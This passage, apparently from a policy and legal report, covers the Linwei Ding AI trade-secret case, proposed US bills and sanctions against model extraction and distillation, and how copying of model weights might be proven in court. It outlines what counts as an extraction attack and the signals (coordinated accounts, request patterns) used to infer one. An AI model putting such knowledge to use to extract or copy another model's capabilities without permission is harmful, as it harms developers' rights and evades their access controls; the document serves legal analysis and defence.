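This was know-how for building the machines that train and run large models, and the department does not mention model weights. The prosecution counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The department's figure of more than 2,000 pages probably covers only the pages that contained the trade secrets.

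An engineer can learn how to build something from documents like these, unlike from weights, and Ding meant to use them for that. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from Ding's Chinese company about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In August 2026 the judge threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions but let his trade-secret convictions stand, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. An espionage conviction requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Ding copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following September and October. An employee who copied a model's weights and looked for a foreign buyer months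 later might escape an espionage charge in the same way.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what Ding had done. Ding must also pay over $189,000 in compensation and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing. These penalties are small compared with the $100 million that Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese company offering someone for such secrets.

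### Bills and sanctions against model extraction

American politicians have proposed new penalties for distillation that would apply whether or not it counts as trade-secret theft. The main bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), was introduced on 15 April. That version defines a model extraction attack as taking a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that forbid such training. The definition therefore covers imitation as well as parameter extraction, and it wouldn't require proof that the weights had leaked.

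The government would have to identify who carries out such attacks and, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains, publish a list of them. It could then impose sanctions. The penalties under discussion include the Commerce Department's trade blacklist and the president's emergency economic powers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The bill applies only to foreign companies and individuals, so an American company that distilled another American company's model would face no penalty under it.

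The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, but neither chamber has passed it. The BLADE Act, a Senate bill from August, was still in committee when Tiwari wrote in the autumn. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a milder House bill from October, which would have a government agency work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them.

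*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three measures to the annual defence bill, but all three are about chips and chip-making equipment. Bills that don't pass by early January lapse with the current Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Democrats will then control both chambers. The unanimous committee vote suggests that a new version of the House bill could still win bipartisan support.

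The government can already impose sanctions for trade-secret theft. Reuters (2026) reported that the State Department did so in February 2026 under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in a case involving hacking tools. In October the department sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) puts the number of targets at five. Using the Act against a distiller would raise the same question as a lawsuit, which is whether the distiller has taken a trade secret.

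### Proving it in court

Nobody has to explain how a model works to prove that someone copied it. A court can decide whether one book copies another, even if both are in a language nobody present can read, by having someone compare the pages. Similarly, an expert can compare two files of weights statistically, and a judge can order the defendant to hand over its file for this purpose. The owner can also identify its secret exactly by producing the weights.

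Besides a match, the owner needs evidence of how the defendant got the weights. The Department of Justice's manual advises prosecutors to establish how the defendant took the secret, so that they can answer a claim of reverse engineering. In Ding's case, prosecutors could trace the information from Google's internal documents to his company laptop, his personal cloud account and then his own computer. The owner of stolen weights would need similar records of who had access to the file and where it went.

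A distilled model's weights don't match the original's, so the developer has to rely on account records. The House bill lists facts from which the government could infer a distiller's purpose, including the volume and pattern of requests, coordinated accounts, a focus on particular skills, and timing that fits the development of another model. Each could have an innocent explanation, but together they could be persuasive. Timing needs particular care, as the confused dates in the September advisory show.

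### Rulings that would settle the open points

An American appeals court could settle most of the uncertainty about distillation by deciding a case in which the distiller used honest accounts, paid for every request and collected only ordinary answers. If the developer won, Compulife would apply to almost any large campaign. If the developer lost, developers would have to rely on contracts, on proof of false accounts, or on Congress. A developer would probably do better in a case about hidden reasoning, but the ruling would resolve less about distillation in general.

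Courts need to decide whether extracting a model's parameters is improper when the customer has promised not to reverse-engineer the service. In Europe, this depends on what counts as a "legally valid duty" in the directive. A ruling on a leaked model that had been online for a day or two would help owners know how quickly they must act.

The EU's highest court could settle the database question by deciding whether training a model collects data or creates it. In a similar case in 2004, the court decided that money spent on drawing up lists of horses entered for races didn't count towards the investment required for database protection. If it treated the cost of training the same way, European developers would have to depend on secrecy as much as American ones do.
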